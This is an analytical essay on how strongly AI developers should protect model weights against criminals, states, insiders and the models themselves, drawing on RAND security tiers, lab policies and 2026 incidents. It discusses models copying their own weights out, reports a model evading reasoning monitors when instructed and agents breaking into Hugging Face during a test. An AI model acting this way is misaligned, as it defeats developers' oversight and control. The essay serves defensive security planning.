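A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. The first capability mainly benefits organised teams, but the second benefits anyone who can get the equipment, so leaking it to the public would be much worse. OpenAI's response to both is to halt development until it has a suitable standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness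 Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that the framework leaves its responses to Critical thresholds unspecified.

For this capability, the most useful evidence would come from government weapons scientists who tested the model in a classified setting. If they found that it could not replace the missing specialist, stopping OC3 attackers would be enough. It would also help to know which stage of the work holds teams back. If the model solved the design but production still needed a large, specialised plant, states would benefit much more than extremist groups, and the case for SL4 would remain.

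### Offensive cyber operations

A model that helps with cyber operations calls for a tier of at least OC3, even if it helps only ordinary criminals, because the people who want that help are hackers. A criminal gang that would use the model to attack hospitals already has the skills to attack the developer. By contrast, most people whom a model would help with biological weapons have little ability to steal its weights.

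OpenAI's High threshold fits that case. A High model can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A Critical model can find and exploit new flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. A state with few skilled hackers could use a Critical model to do what only leading agencies can do now. To steal the weights, such a state might hire outside help or use intelligence officers to recruit an employee, so OC4 and SL4 are the natural match for a Critical model.

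How much a stolen model would help the strongest states depends on the harm. They can already break into power grids, so the model would add little to the probability that they black out a city, but it would add more to the number of operations they could run at once. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. An agency limited by its number of skilled staff could run many more with a model that does their work. If the harm is mass espionage or sabotage in a future war, weight security must therefore stop the strongest states too, and one of them might give the theft top priority.

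Google recommends only SL2+ for its cyber threshold. It accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft. In the formula, this means Google is arguing that *u* is small, not that a state is unlikely to succeed. It also says that higher security would slow innovation. Anthropic and Google both doubt that defenders can offset biological uplift in the same way, which is a reason to treat cyber and biological capabilities differently.

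Google's argument is strongest when defenders get the model first. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders use it to fix 800 of them in three months. A thief who gets the weights on the first day can exploit all 1,000, while one who gets them three months later can exploit only 200. Security that only delays a theft is therefore very valuable, especially before release. A developer could reasonably use SL4 during training and the first months of use, then relax it.

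But some of the most important systems are slow to receive software fixes. A hospital may run a scanner for fifteen years without updating it, and a factory may be unable to stop its machines to install a patch. Attackers can also use a stolen model to look for flaws in software written after the theft. Whether SL2+ is enough depends on how quickly organisations apply fixes, which researchers could measure. If most critical systems received fixes within days of an AI finding a flaw, Google's recommendation would be much easier to accept.

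OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed three and a half weeks later that it had. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. In a test built around 20 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

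According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused part of the model's training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs continued. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. In the August announcement, OpenAI also promised stronger protection for the weights and tighter limits on network access.

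None of these announcements names the attackers that the stronger protection should stop. OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A thief is a malicious user too, but for such users OpenAI describes refusals, filters, monitoring and account restrictions. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, but neither refusals nor the other safeguards would hold back a thief for long.

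OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, but it could say whether it aims to stop OC3 or OC4 operations without telling an attacker anything useful. The public evidence for Astra's capability is strong, but outsiders have almost no evidence with which to assess premise 4. Anthropic offers no threshold for comparison, because version 3.4 has no row for cyber operations.

### Automated AI research

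A model that can do AI research would mainly benefit states with large computing clusters, and foreign AI companies that those states could help or command. They could use the model to build more powerful systems, which might then give them several of the other dangerous capabilities. A terrorist group would gain little, because it lacks the computing power to train anything with the results. Google likewise describes the danger as coming from an actor "with adequate computational resources".

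Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI research speeds up dramatically, which Anthropic defines as twice the normal rate of progress. For example, if better chips and methods normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by about 81, which is two years' growth in one. For the speedup to count, automation must plausibly have caused much of it, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

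In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its speed-up test is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, because the overall rate stays constant. That makes sense as a test for runaway progress, but it may underestimate what a thief would gain. Suppose research at the leading companies would have slowed to half its usual rate, and the model restores it to normal. The model has not crossed Anthropic's threshold by this test, but a state that steals it might also double its research speed. A developer that chooses its security by the matching rule should therefore measure how much the model would speed up the thief's research.

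For a model that speeds up research without replacing the researchers, OC4 seems like the right tier. A rival state would want to steal the model, though perhaps not as its top target. Google recommends SL3 for such a model because it expects much of the gain to come from systems of models built into a company's working methods, which would make the weights alone less useful. This is a good argument if the thief cannot copy those methods. It would fail if outside researchers, given only the model, quickly achieved most of the same speed-up.

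OpenAI sets its High threshold earlier, at the point where a model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer. It requires security controls at that point, partly so that it has made the necessary investments before a model reaches Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

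A model that fully automates the research staff's work can rebuild much of the developer's working method by itself, so Google's reason for discounting the weights mostly no longer applies. The strongest states would probably make stealing such a model their top priority, so the weights need protection against OC5 attackers, which corresponds to SL5.

Anthropic recommends a strong argument that no user or team, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument covers theft as well as ordinary use. Yet Anthropic estimates that it would require security roughly in line with SL4, RAND's level for stopping a state's *standard* operations but not its top-priority ones. In 2025, Anthropic expected that a comparable threshold might require more than ASL-4, its standard against theft by states.

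How much the extra level matters depends on the state's priorities. Suppose that, during the period when the model is valuable, a state runs five standard operations against the developer. Under SL4 each has a 5 per cent chance of success, and under SL5 a 1 per cent chance. The state may also run one top-priority operation, with a 60 per cent chance under SL4 and 15 per cent under SL5. If the attempts are independent, the state's overall chance of getting the weights is:

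| Chance that the state runs a top-priority operation | Theft under SL4 | Theft under SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 per cent | 27% | 6% |
| 50 per cent | 46% | 12% |
| 90 per cent | 64% | 18% |

These invented figures show that SL4 may be too weak even against a state that never makes the theft a top priority, because standard operations are cheap enough to repeat. They also show that SL5 would not guarantee safety.

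Anthropic's choice of SL4 is easiest to defend as only an estimate, which Anthropic ties to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. If one of those attackers would mount an OC5 operation, the developer has to go beyond SL4. The recommendation can therefore be consistent, but a company that budgets for SL4 now may learn too late that it needed the more expensive level.

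A stronger defence is that nobody has shown how to protect a large training cluster at SL5. If Anthropic recommended SL5 to the whole industry, it would in effect be recommending that everyone stop before this threshold. Some people would welcome that, but companies and governments that reject a halt might ignore the recommendation altogether. SL4 would be a large improvement on their current security, and a regulator could plausibly demand it within a few years.

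Rapid progress probably wouldn't protect a company from top-priority operations, even though they are slow. RAND allows several years for one, and a model that doubles the rate of progress may be obsolete in months. The delay would protect such a model if the state had to begin a new operation for each one, but an intelligence agency would more likely target the company, establish itself inside over several years, and take the best model available when it succeeded. Rapid progress might even make the theft more attractive, since the state could fall a generation behind while it waited.

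Google also recommends SL4 for full automation. It calls for "exceptional security" even if this substantially hinders innovation, with measures such as isolating the weights and strengthening data centres. Google warns that a theft could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against rapidly improving AI in hostile hands. RAND designed SL4 to withstand a state's routine operations, which is hard to reconcile with that warning.

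SL4 is a reasonable minimum for an industry that cannot yet build anything better, but it does not support premise 4 for a model that fully automates AI research. The required tier could fall to OC4 if intelligence agencies found that rival states had no serious interest in the model or too little computing power to benefit from it. It could also fall if those states had equally good models of their own, since stealing this one would then add much less.

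### A model that may act against its developers

Applying the matching rule means identifying who would become more dangerous with the weights. When the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, this includes people who mean no harm. A company that steals the model to improve its products might run it without the monitoring that kept it in check. Google lists this among its reasons for protecting models that speed up AI research, because after a theft someone may deploy them "without adequate control and oversight". The attackers to exclude would then be any organisations able to run the model on a large scale, including some states and state-backed companies. That suggests OC4 for a capable model that its developer does not trust.

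The model may also try to copy its own weights to outside computers, which researchers call self-exfiltration. RAND's tiers fit this case poorly, because a model working for its developer may have no money or infrastructure of its own but already be inside the developer's systems. It may be as good at finding software flaws as a state's hackers, but it would have to persuade a person to enter a building for it. Google still uses the RAND levels for this case because it considers them the most useful reference available, though it acknowledges that they were not specifically designed for it.

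SL3 is a sensible minimum, since RAND designed it for attackers who begin with legitimate access. SL4's hardware limits on outgoing data would also be particularly useful, because they work the same way whether a spy, an employee or the model sends the data.

Anthropic recommends no security level for the risk of sabotage by AI systems. Its threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and the ability to carry out sabotage in secret. A developer should argue that such a system will not make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The evidence could include tests of the model's capabilities, restrictions and monitoring inside the company, and signs that the model has no tendency to deceive. Omitting a security level is reasonable for sabotage, which doesn't require stolen weights, but it leaves open how hard it should be for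 the model to copy itself out of the company's systems.

Google begins periodic assessments when a model understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. At that stage, it requires only security it judges adequate. Its SL3 and SL4 recommendations apply later, when a model can speed up AI research. If a model became skilled at hacking and evasion before then, Google could for a time have no specific security goal for it apart from the SL2+ it recommends at its cyber threshold.

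OpenAI's tests of Astra provide some evidence about both how the model behaves and how hard its behaviour is to check. During an earlier cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI then built tests in which a model could either do a very hard task or attack the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, OpenAI's previous model tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. But OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling the reasoning that monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to.

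The first result makes a self-exfiltration attempt less likely, but the second makes one harder to notice. A developer in that position has more reason to rely on isolation and limits on outgoing data, which do not depend on reading the model's reasoning correctly. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the monitored models.

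Better evidence about models' aims could lower the required tier. If developers could reliably show that a model would not try to copy itself, even when it had the opportunity and believed nobody was watching, the tier would depend only on human thieves. If a model were confirmed to have tried, the developer would need to treat it as an attacker with whatever technical skills its tests had revealed, even if no outside group had shown interest in the weights.

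## Where insiders fit

An engineer who runs the model already has access to the weights, which an outside attacker spends months and a great deal of money trying to reach. An insider therefore does not need most of the resources by which RAND ranks attackers, yet RAND puts insiders in the same tier, OC3, as criminal syndicates.

RAND put insiders and criminal syndicates in one tier because a developer has to invest about as much to stop either. The tier therefore reflects the defender's spending for insiders and the attacker's for outsiders. That works well enough for a scale of security levels, but it makes the matching rule harder to apply, because people with access differ widely in what they want and who is helping them.

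### Four people with access

| Insider | What the person brings | Who could end up with the weights | Tier of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless employee | A mistake, with no wish to harm anyone | Whoever exploits the mistake | Any, from OC1 up |
| A disgruntled employee acting alone | Legitimate access and knowledge of the systems | The employee, or everyone if the employee publishes them | OC3 |
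| An employee whom a state recruits or coerces | The same access, with a state's planning and money behind it | The state | OC4 or OC5 |
| A senior person with the widest access | Access, plus the authority to change the rules | The senior person, or anyone who deceives or recruits that person | OC3 alone, higher with a state's help |

A careless employee is a weakness that attackers can exploit. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The break-in began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. The damage from such a mistake depends on who finds it, so carelessness has no tier of its own.

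OC3 best describes the disgruntled employee acting alone, whom RAND names in its definition. This person has no organisation to supply money, specialists or a safe place to keep the stolen weights. But the weights might make the employee much more dangerous. Most engineers at AI companies know little about pathogens, so a model that helps novices make biological weapons would help them too. Very few would want that help, but more might publish the weights out of anger or principle, making the model available to everyone who did.

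A state can provide the support that a lone employee lacks. RAND's tiers classify operations rather than individuals, so when an intelligence agency directs an employee, the operation belongs to OC4 or OC5, even if the employee is ordinary. Calling that person an "OC3 insider" would badly understate the threat.

Senior people are also difficult to guard against because most safeguards against staff rely on someone with more authority who can refuse a request or investigate a suspicion. A chief executive can approve an exception or replace the head of security, and colleagues may hesitate to object. Even a loyal executive might make such a decision at the urging of a trusted friend or adviser who is working for a state.

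### RAND's protections against insiders

RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model but warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Reducing insider risk is a main goal of SL3. The table lists some of the measures that affect staff, and each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Staff get only the permissions their jobs need; the company logs access and trains new employees in basic security |
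| SL2 | The company logs every sensitive interaction and runs drills to find employees who ignore the rules |
| SL3 | An insider-threat programme; approval by several people for sensitive actions; security tests that include attacks by insiders |
| SL4 | A more advanced programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | Supervision of everyone with physical access; encryption keys that nobody can recover by another route; personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |

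The SL3 measures also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or laptop. If no employee acting alone can copy the weights, an outsider with one employee's credentials can't either, so an insider programme is useful even to a company that trusts its staff completely.

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but disagreed about how feasible it was to recruit or plant one and how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some thought a developer could not keep its weights secure without cutting that number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND proposes easing the conflict by letting people use the weights, for example to run experiments, through software that makes copying difficult.

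### An attacker, a route or both

If the analyst treats insiders as a class of attacker, they join the list of people who might want the weights, with their own chance of theft, *p*, and their own uplift, *u*. As in the toy case, one such employee can then raise the required tier to OC3. This works well for an employee acting alone, but it is misleading for a state's recruit, because the state will have the weights, which makes the recruit's own uplift irrelevant.

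If insiders count only as a route for outside attackers, they are not listed as attackers themselves. Instead, the analyst raises each outsider's *p* according to how likely that outsider is to get help from inside. This handles recruitment well but overlooks an employee with a grudge and no accomplices. A developer whose only outside attacker was the amateur in the toy case would conclude that SL1 was enough, even if one of its employees shared the amateur's intentions.

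RAND in effect uses both answers, since it counts disgruntled employees among the actors in OC3 and lists bribery, extortion and the placing of job candidates among its attack vectors. The matching rule should include both too. The analyst should list employees who might misuse or publish the weights themselves, then consider how much an employee's help would improve each listed outsider's chances.

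The second step can matter even when the outsider is not a state. In the toy case, the extremist group's 5 per cent chance of theft under SL3 added 0.1 points of risk, the most the developer could accept. Suppose the 5 per cent covered only break-ins from outside. If the group also has a 2 per cent chance of recruiting someone with access who would succeed half the time, its chance of getting the weights rises to 6 per cent and the added risk to 0.12 points, which is over the limit. Protections that cut the recruit's chance of success to one in ten would bring the added risk back to about 0.10 points.

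A developer can reasonably leave employees who work for a state out of its safety argument if it has good evidence that the state would gain nothing dangerous from the model and that the state's copy wouldn't spread. That evidence doesn't justify ignoring all insiders, because criminals and terrorists can recruit them too.

### The May 2025 amendment

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which covered most non-state attackers, listed "internal employees" among those it had to stop. But a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divided insider risk into two kinds. "Basic insider risk" came from someone without access to systems that process the weights. "Sophisticated insider risk" came from someone with continuing access to those systems or the ability to request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated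 ones out of scope, along with any insider whom a state had compromised.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because skill isn't part of the definition. A new graduate who can request an hour's access counts as a sophisticated insider, while the basic category includes even a skilled hacker in the accounts department.

The division dates from 14 May 2025. Before then, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an employee had to be both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state to fall outside the standard. After the amendment, an employee fell outside it by being either state-compromised or "sophisticated" in the word's new meaning. The standard no longer covered an engineer with access who acted alone out of anger or took a bribe from a criminal gang.

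Anthropic described this amendment as a "minor revision". A critical post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses the company of quietly weakening its policy over time, including its protections against insiders, without forthright public acknowledgement. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic's public record sets out the new exclusion beside the old one. "Minor" is also hard to defend, because the amendment released Anthropic from its promise to be highly protected against the employees who can reach the weights, who are the ones best placed to take them.

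Anthropic's stated reason for leaving out state programmes, that they would gain little from the model, doesn't justify the change. Few engineers with access to the weights have a weapons programme or any training in biology, so the model might help one of them as much as it would help any other novice. To leave such people out, a developer has to argue instead that they are unlikely to try to steal the weights, or that other controls would stop them.

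Both arguments have some merit. A company chooses its employees, can investigate them, and has commercial reasons to protect the weights. In October 2024 Anthropic also published plans for ASL-3 controls on people with access. These included removing standing high-level access to the weights, requiring a reason and a colleague's approval for temporary access, and planting fake weights to expose anyone looking for the real ones. Version 2.2 promised further improvements. The exclusion therefore shows only that Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against an engineer stealing the model, not that an engineer could easily do so.

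A developer can stop criminal groups and still fall short of SL3, because the measures that work against a syndicate overlap only partly with those that work against staff, and RAND's SL3 benchmark includes both. A company might keep its software up to date, watch its network closely and stop every criminal group that attacks from outside, yet allow a single employee to copy the weights unobserved. That company would meet half of the goal of SL3, and if it used its security to support premise 4, it could claim only that nobody dangerous will obtain the weights unless someone with access helps. When a security review rates a company just below SL3, it is therefore worth asking whether the missing protection is against criminal groups or against insiders.

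### Staff at cloud and data-centre partners

Anthropic's models run partly on machines that belong to other companies, including Amazon and Google. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that this put Anthropic in breach of version 2.2 of its policy, which was then in force. Under the standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. A senior executive at a cloud company could give such a team physical access to the machines that hold the weights, and the critic did not believe Anthropic could prevent this.

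An Anthropic employee replied that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. On this reading, an insider is anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer, and the employee cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA's account of insider threats in support. Insiders are difficult to defend against for much the same reasons wherever they work. The companies involved also have their own reasons to vet these people and limit their number, so the employee thought that further protection would bring limited benefit. The employee's main concern at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a theft by a cloud company would add little to that risk.

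The critic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors, and had several arguments from the text:

- The footnote that defines the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees".
- A separate clause requires Anthropic to document how it will meet the standard when a model runs in a partner's environment. That would be an odd requirement if the partner's staff did not count.
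- If access makes someone an insider, Anthropic could send its weights to the head of a rival company and then call that person a sophisticated insider.
- The exclusion for about ten non-state groups doesn't cover cloud companies either, since nobody needs an unknown software flaw when standing beside the machine.

The critic's reading of the policy is better supported, mainly by the footnote and the partner clause. But the Anthropic employee better describes the practical problem when a data-centre technician acts alone. That technician has nearly the same opportunities as one employed by Anthropic, and it would be strange for a standard to treat them very differently. The Anthropic employee's reading doesn't apply to an operation that the partner's management orders, because the attacker is then a company using its own espionage team, and the standard explicitly covers corporate espionage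 teams.

The participants also disagreed about whether such an operation was plausible. The critic guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had a team capable of it, and a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Another participant in a related exchange put the chance that Microsoft had such a team at about zero, because the theft would be a serious crime and exposure would permanently damage the company. None of them had direct evidence. The critic mainly objected that the promise seemed unrealistically strict for a company in Anthropic's position.

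In a safety argument about known biological weapons, a cloud company that stole the weights to improve its products would matter little. The theft would not make it more likely to release a pathogen, so security would need to stop the company only if its copy might reach someone else. The theft would matter more if the model could automate AI research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI, and a stolen model could speed up their work, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

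Individual partner staff matter to both arguments because there are so many of them. The critic had understood the policy to exclude perhaps 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 75 people, the chance of at least one theft is about 0.7 per cent. With 2,500 people, it is about 22 per cent. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, and many partner staff would have less useful access than Anthropic's own engineers. But the Mistral leak came from a customer's employee, and a developer can't treat a group of this size as a small exception.

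Encryption that keeps the weights unreadable to whoever runs the machine would settle much of the dispute in practice. Partner staff could then do their jobs without being able to read the model, and their label in the policy would matter less. Until developers have that protection, they should state plainly in a safety argument whether it covers partner staff. The Anthropic employee agreed to push for clearer wording.

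### Limits on the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes a far stricter position on insiders for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer be able to argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The necessary controls would apply to employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. The passage does not mention cloud partners' staff.

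The 2026 recommendation excludes nobody, unlike the 2025 standard, which excluded anyone who could request access to the weights. But like Anthropic's other recommendations for the industry, it is not a promise, and it applies to a much more powerful kind of model.

The difference in capability is a good reason for the stricter rule. Today, a chief executive who wants to do something terrible needs many employees to go along with it, and some would refuse or tell somebody. A model that can do the work of the whole research staff removes much of that check. The person who controls it could design new weapons or train a more obedient successor model with very few people knowing.

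An employee can misuse a model on the company's own computers without stealing its weights, perhaps through an internal version with fewer safeguards than customers get. Even perfect weight security does not reduce this risk. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for months makes no difference here, because the model's answers may fill only a few pages.

Unlike theft, this kind of misuse can undermine the safety argument even if premise 4, that nobody dangerous will obtain the weights, remains true. Premise 2 fails if the developer gives its staff tools that run the model without the usual safeguards, and premise 3 fails if employees can switch the safeguards off. A developer that has tested only the public version of its model has not measured this part of the risk.

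Anthropic recommends an internal usage policy, backed by monitoring, controls and barriers between parts of the company. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. These measures should work reasonably well against ordinary employees, but they are weaker against the person who appoints the people who read the logs.

A rule that two people must approve sensitive actions has the same weakness. Suppose each of two employees has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the model. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both are willing is 1 in 10,000. But if one of them is the chief executive, who can promote or dismiss the other, and the other gives in to pressure half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 200. To restrain a chief executive, a company therefore needs approvers whose careers the executive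 does not control, such as board members or an outside body with access to the logs.

Anthropic recommends these controls only for models that automate research. Its recommendation for known weapons covers only the company's products and stolen weights, so it does not cover an employee who uses an internal version without safeguards to plan a biological attack. Such a person is much less likely than an outside terrorist, but the safety argument should cover both.

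### Espionage and recruitment in 2026

The clearest recent insider case at a leading developer is an alleged attempt to record conversations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026) that he hid the recorder about two days before staff found it, in a room whose meetings he had no authority to attend. They charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

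*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired the employee and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The company also said it had evidence that he planned to hide more devices. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

Evidence of a state's involvement comes from the argument over bail. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) relays WIRED's account of a court filing in which prosecutors allege that the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official bought business-class tickets home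 for the engineer's wife and infant son.

On 19 October a judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). By 25 November he was free on bond, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). He is presumed innocent. A job offer from a foreign government is also quite different from an order to spy, so it would be premature to count this as a state operation.

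If the allegations are true, the main target was what executives knew. Spying of this kind threatens algorithmic insights more than weights. The case also shows that an employee can go after sensitive material without having formal access to it. OpenAI found the recorder quickly, though the room had no security camera when someone installed it.

Senior insiders pose a particular difficulty because they may ignore security warnings. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites a former FBI counterintelligence operative who told Fortune that companies need a way for others to step in when an executive won't listen to warnings.

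States may also try to place people at AI companies from the start. In a filing to the US financial regulator before its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and would probably keep trying (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies have reason to list every possible risk in such filings, but Anthropic reported that the attempts to get hired had already happened. It is unclear from the filing how many of these applicants worked for states and how many only wanted a salary.

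Outsiders can also impersonate insiders. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes campaigns in which hackers impersonated well-known people to approach US policy researchers, then tried to get into the researchers' cloud accounts. The targets did not hold any weights, but the campaigns illustrate why a developer should verify requests that appear to come from its own staff.

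Companies are responding by hiring counterintelligence staff and restricting physical access. Ma reports workforce data showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from 9. Constantin describes turnstiles and closed-off areas at OpenAI's offices, and a building for Meta's most advanced AI work that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. The hiring shows that companies take the threat seriously, but not how many spies there are or whether the new staff will catch them.

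Given these cases, a developer can't reasonably set the chance of recruitment at zero. But the cases aren't enough to estimate that chance, because none involves a confirmed theft of weights and the most successful insiders would go unnoticed. An analyst can use the cases to choose which scenarios to test, such as whether one engineer with a state's help could copy a model, and then estimate *p* from the results.

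### Models as insiders

Like an employee, a model that works inside the company may read its code, run experiments and have permission to use systems close to the model's own weights. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic counts AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour it plans to monitor. An outsider might manipulate the model into helping with a theft, which would make the model a route for the attacker, much like a recruited employee. If the model tries to copy itself out without any outsider's involvement, it is itself an attacker.

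Treating models as insiders is a sensible way to decide what they may access. Limited permissions, logs and approval for sensitive actions, which companies already use for human staff, can also be used for models. A company can also monitor a model far more closely than would be acceptable with a person.

Background checks, the threat of prison, and the assumption that colleagues are independent of one another do not carry over from human insiders to AI models. If one engineer in a thousand would help a thief, most of that engineer's colleagues would still object. But thousands of copies of one model may all share the same fault, so a second copy is a poor choice to approve the first one's actions. A developer that relies on two approvals should get one of them from a person, or at least from a model with different training.

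## Whether AI tools let weaker attackers reach higher tiers

RAND published its five tiers in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026. RAND defined each tier by people, time and money, which made sense when only skilled people could do skilled work. An attacker can now hand much of that work to an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own with ordinary software tools. If agents let a criminal syndicate do what only a state agency could do in 2024, SL3 may no longer protect a developer that chose it to stop the syndicate.

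RAND allowed for this by describing its scores for attack techniques as estimates of current feasibility and warning that some might change substantially. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would accept a technique's cost and risk, so cheaper labour can raise a score even if the attacker learns nothing new.

### An OC3 group with the labour of OC4

An OC3 operation has ten professionals working for several months, which is five person-years if "several" means six. An OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, or 100 person-years, so AI would have to multiply the OC3 group's labour by twenty to match it.

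If the group spends half of its $1 million budget on AI, it has about $5,300 for each of the 95 extra person-years. That may be enough for simple work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available agents finished a set of hacking challenges for under $20 in total, including harder ones that nearly everyone in an earlier trial had failed in eight hours. At $20 a day, a year of 250 working days would cost $5,000. Progress against a well-defended company would cost far more. But some attackers pay nothing for AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on AI access stolen from paying customers.

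Even with enough labour, the group would lack several things that RAND gives an OC4 operation.

| Feature of an OC4 operation | Can AI labour supply it to an OC3 group? |
|---|---|
| The working time of many skilled hackers | Largely |
| Experience in recruiting informants and in physical operations | In part; AI can research people and plan, but a person has to meet the recruit or enter the building |
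| A year to work in | In part; agents work in parallel, but winning an employee's trust still takes months |
| A budget of $10 million | No, though cheap labour makes $1 million go further |
| Vast infrastructure | In part; agents can rent and run servers |
| Legal cover | No; the police can still arrest the members |
| Interception of communications | No; this depends on a state's power over networks |

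Legal cover also lets a state agency try again the day after an operation fails, while a criminal group may lose its members to prison. OC5 operations also have access that a state has built up over decades, which a criminal group can't produce in a few months however many AI agents it runs.

The group therefore ends up close to OC4 in attacks that need only software and close to OC3 in everything else. RAND's experts rated eight techniques infeasible for attackers below OC4. AI may let a smaller group use the ones for which it lacked only the expertise, but those that need a state's powers should remain infeasible.

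AI narrows the gaps between the lower tiers much more than those between the higher ones, because OC1 and OC2 differ mainly in skill, time and modest sums of money. An amateur with a capable agent and $1,000 may now do what took a professional several weeks. RAND's OC3 insider has access but much less expertise than a syndicate, and an agent could supply the missing expertise.

AI tools may make the most difference to groups that have money but no hackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts the cost of the 1995 sarin attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo at $69 million, nearly seven times the budget of an OC4 operation. Such a group can't easily hire hackers, who might refuse or go to the police, but an AI agent without safeguards would do neither. This weakens one of the better arguments for the uplift view, that people who need a model's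 help to make a weapon are usually also bad at stealing one.

### What government tests measured

Evidence about AI and hacking has gone out of date quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the trial, 157 people tried to complete three chains of attack, with half of the participants using chatbots such as GPT-5. On the easiest chain, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Most of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI.

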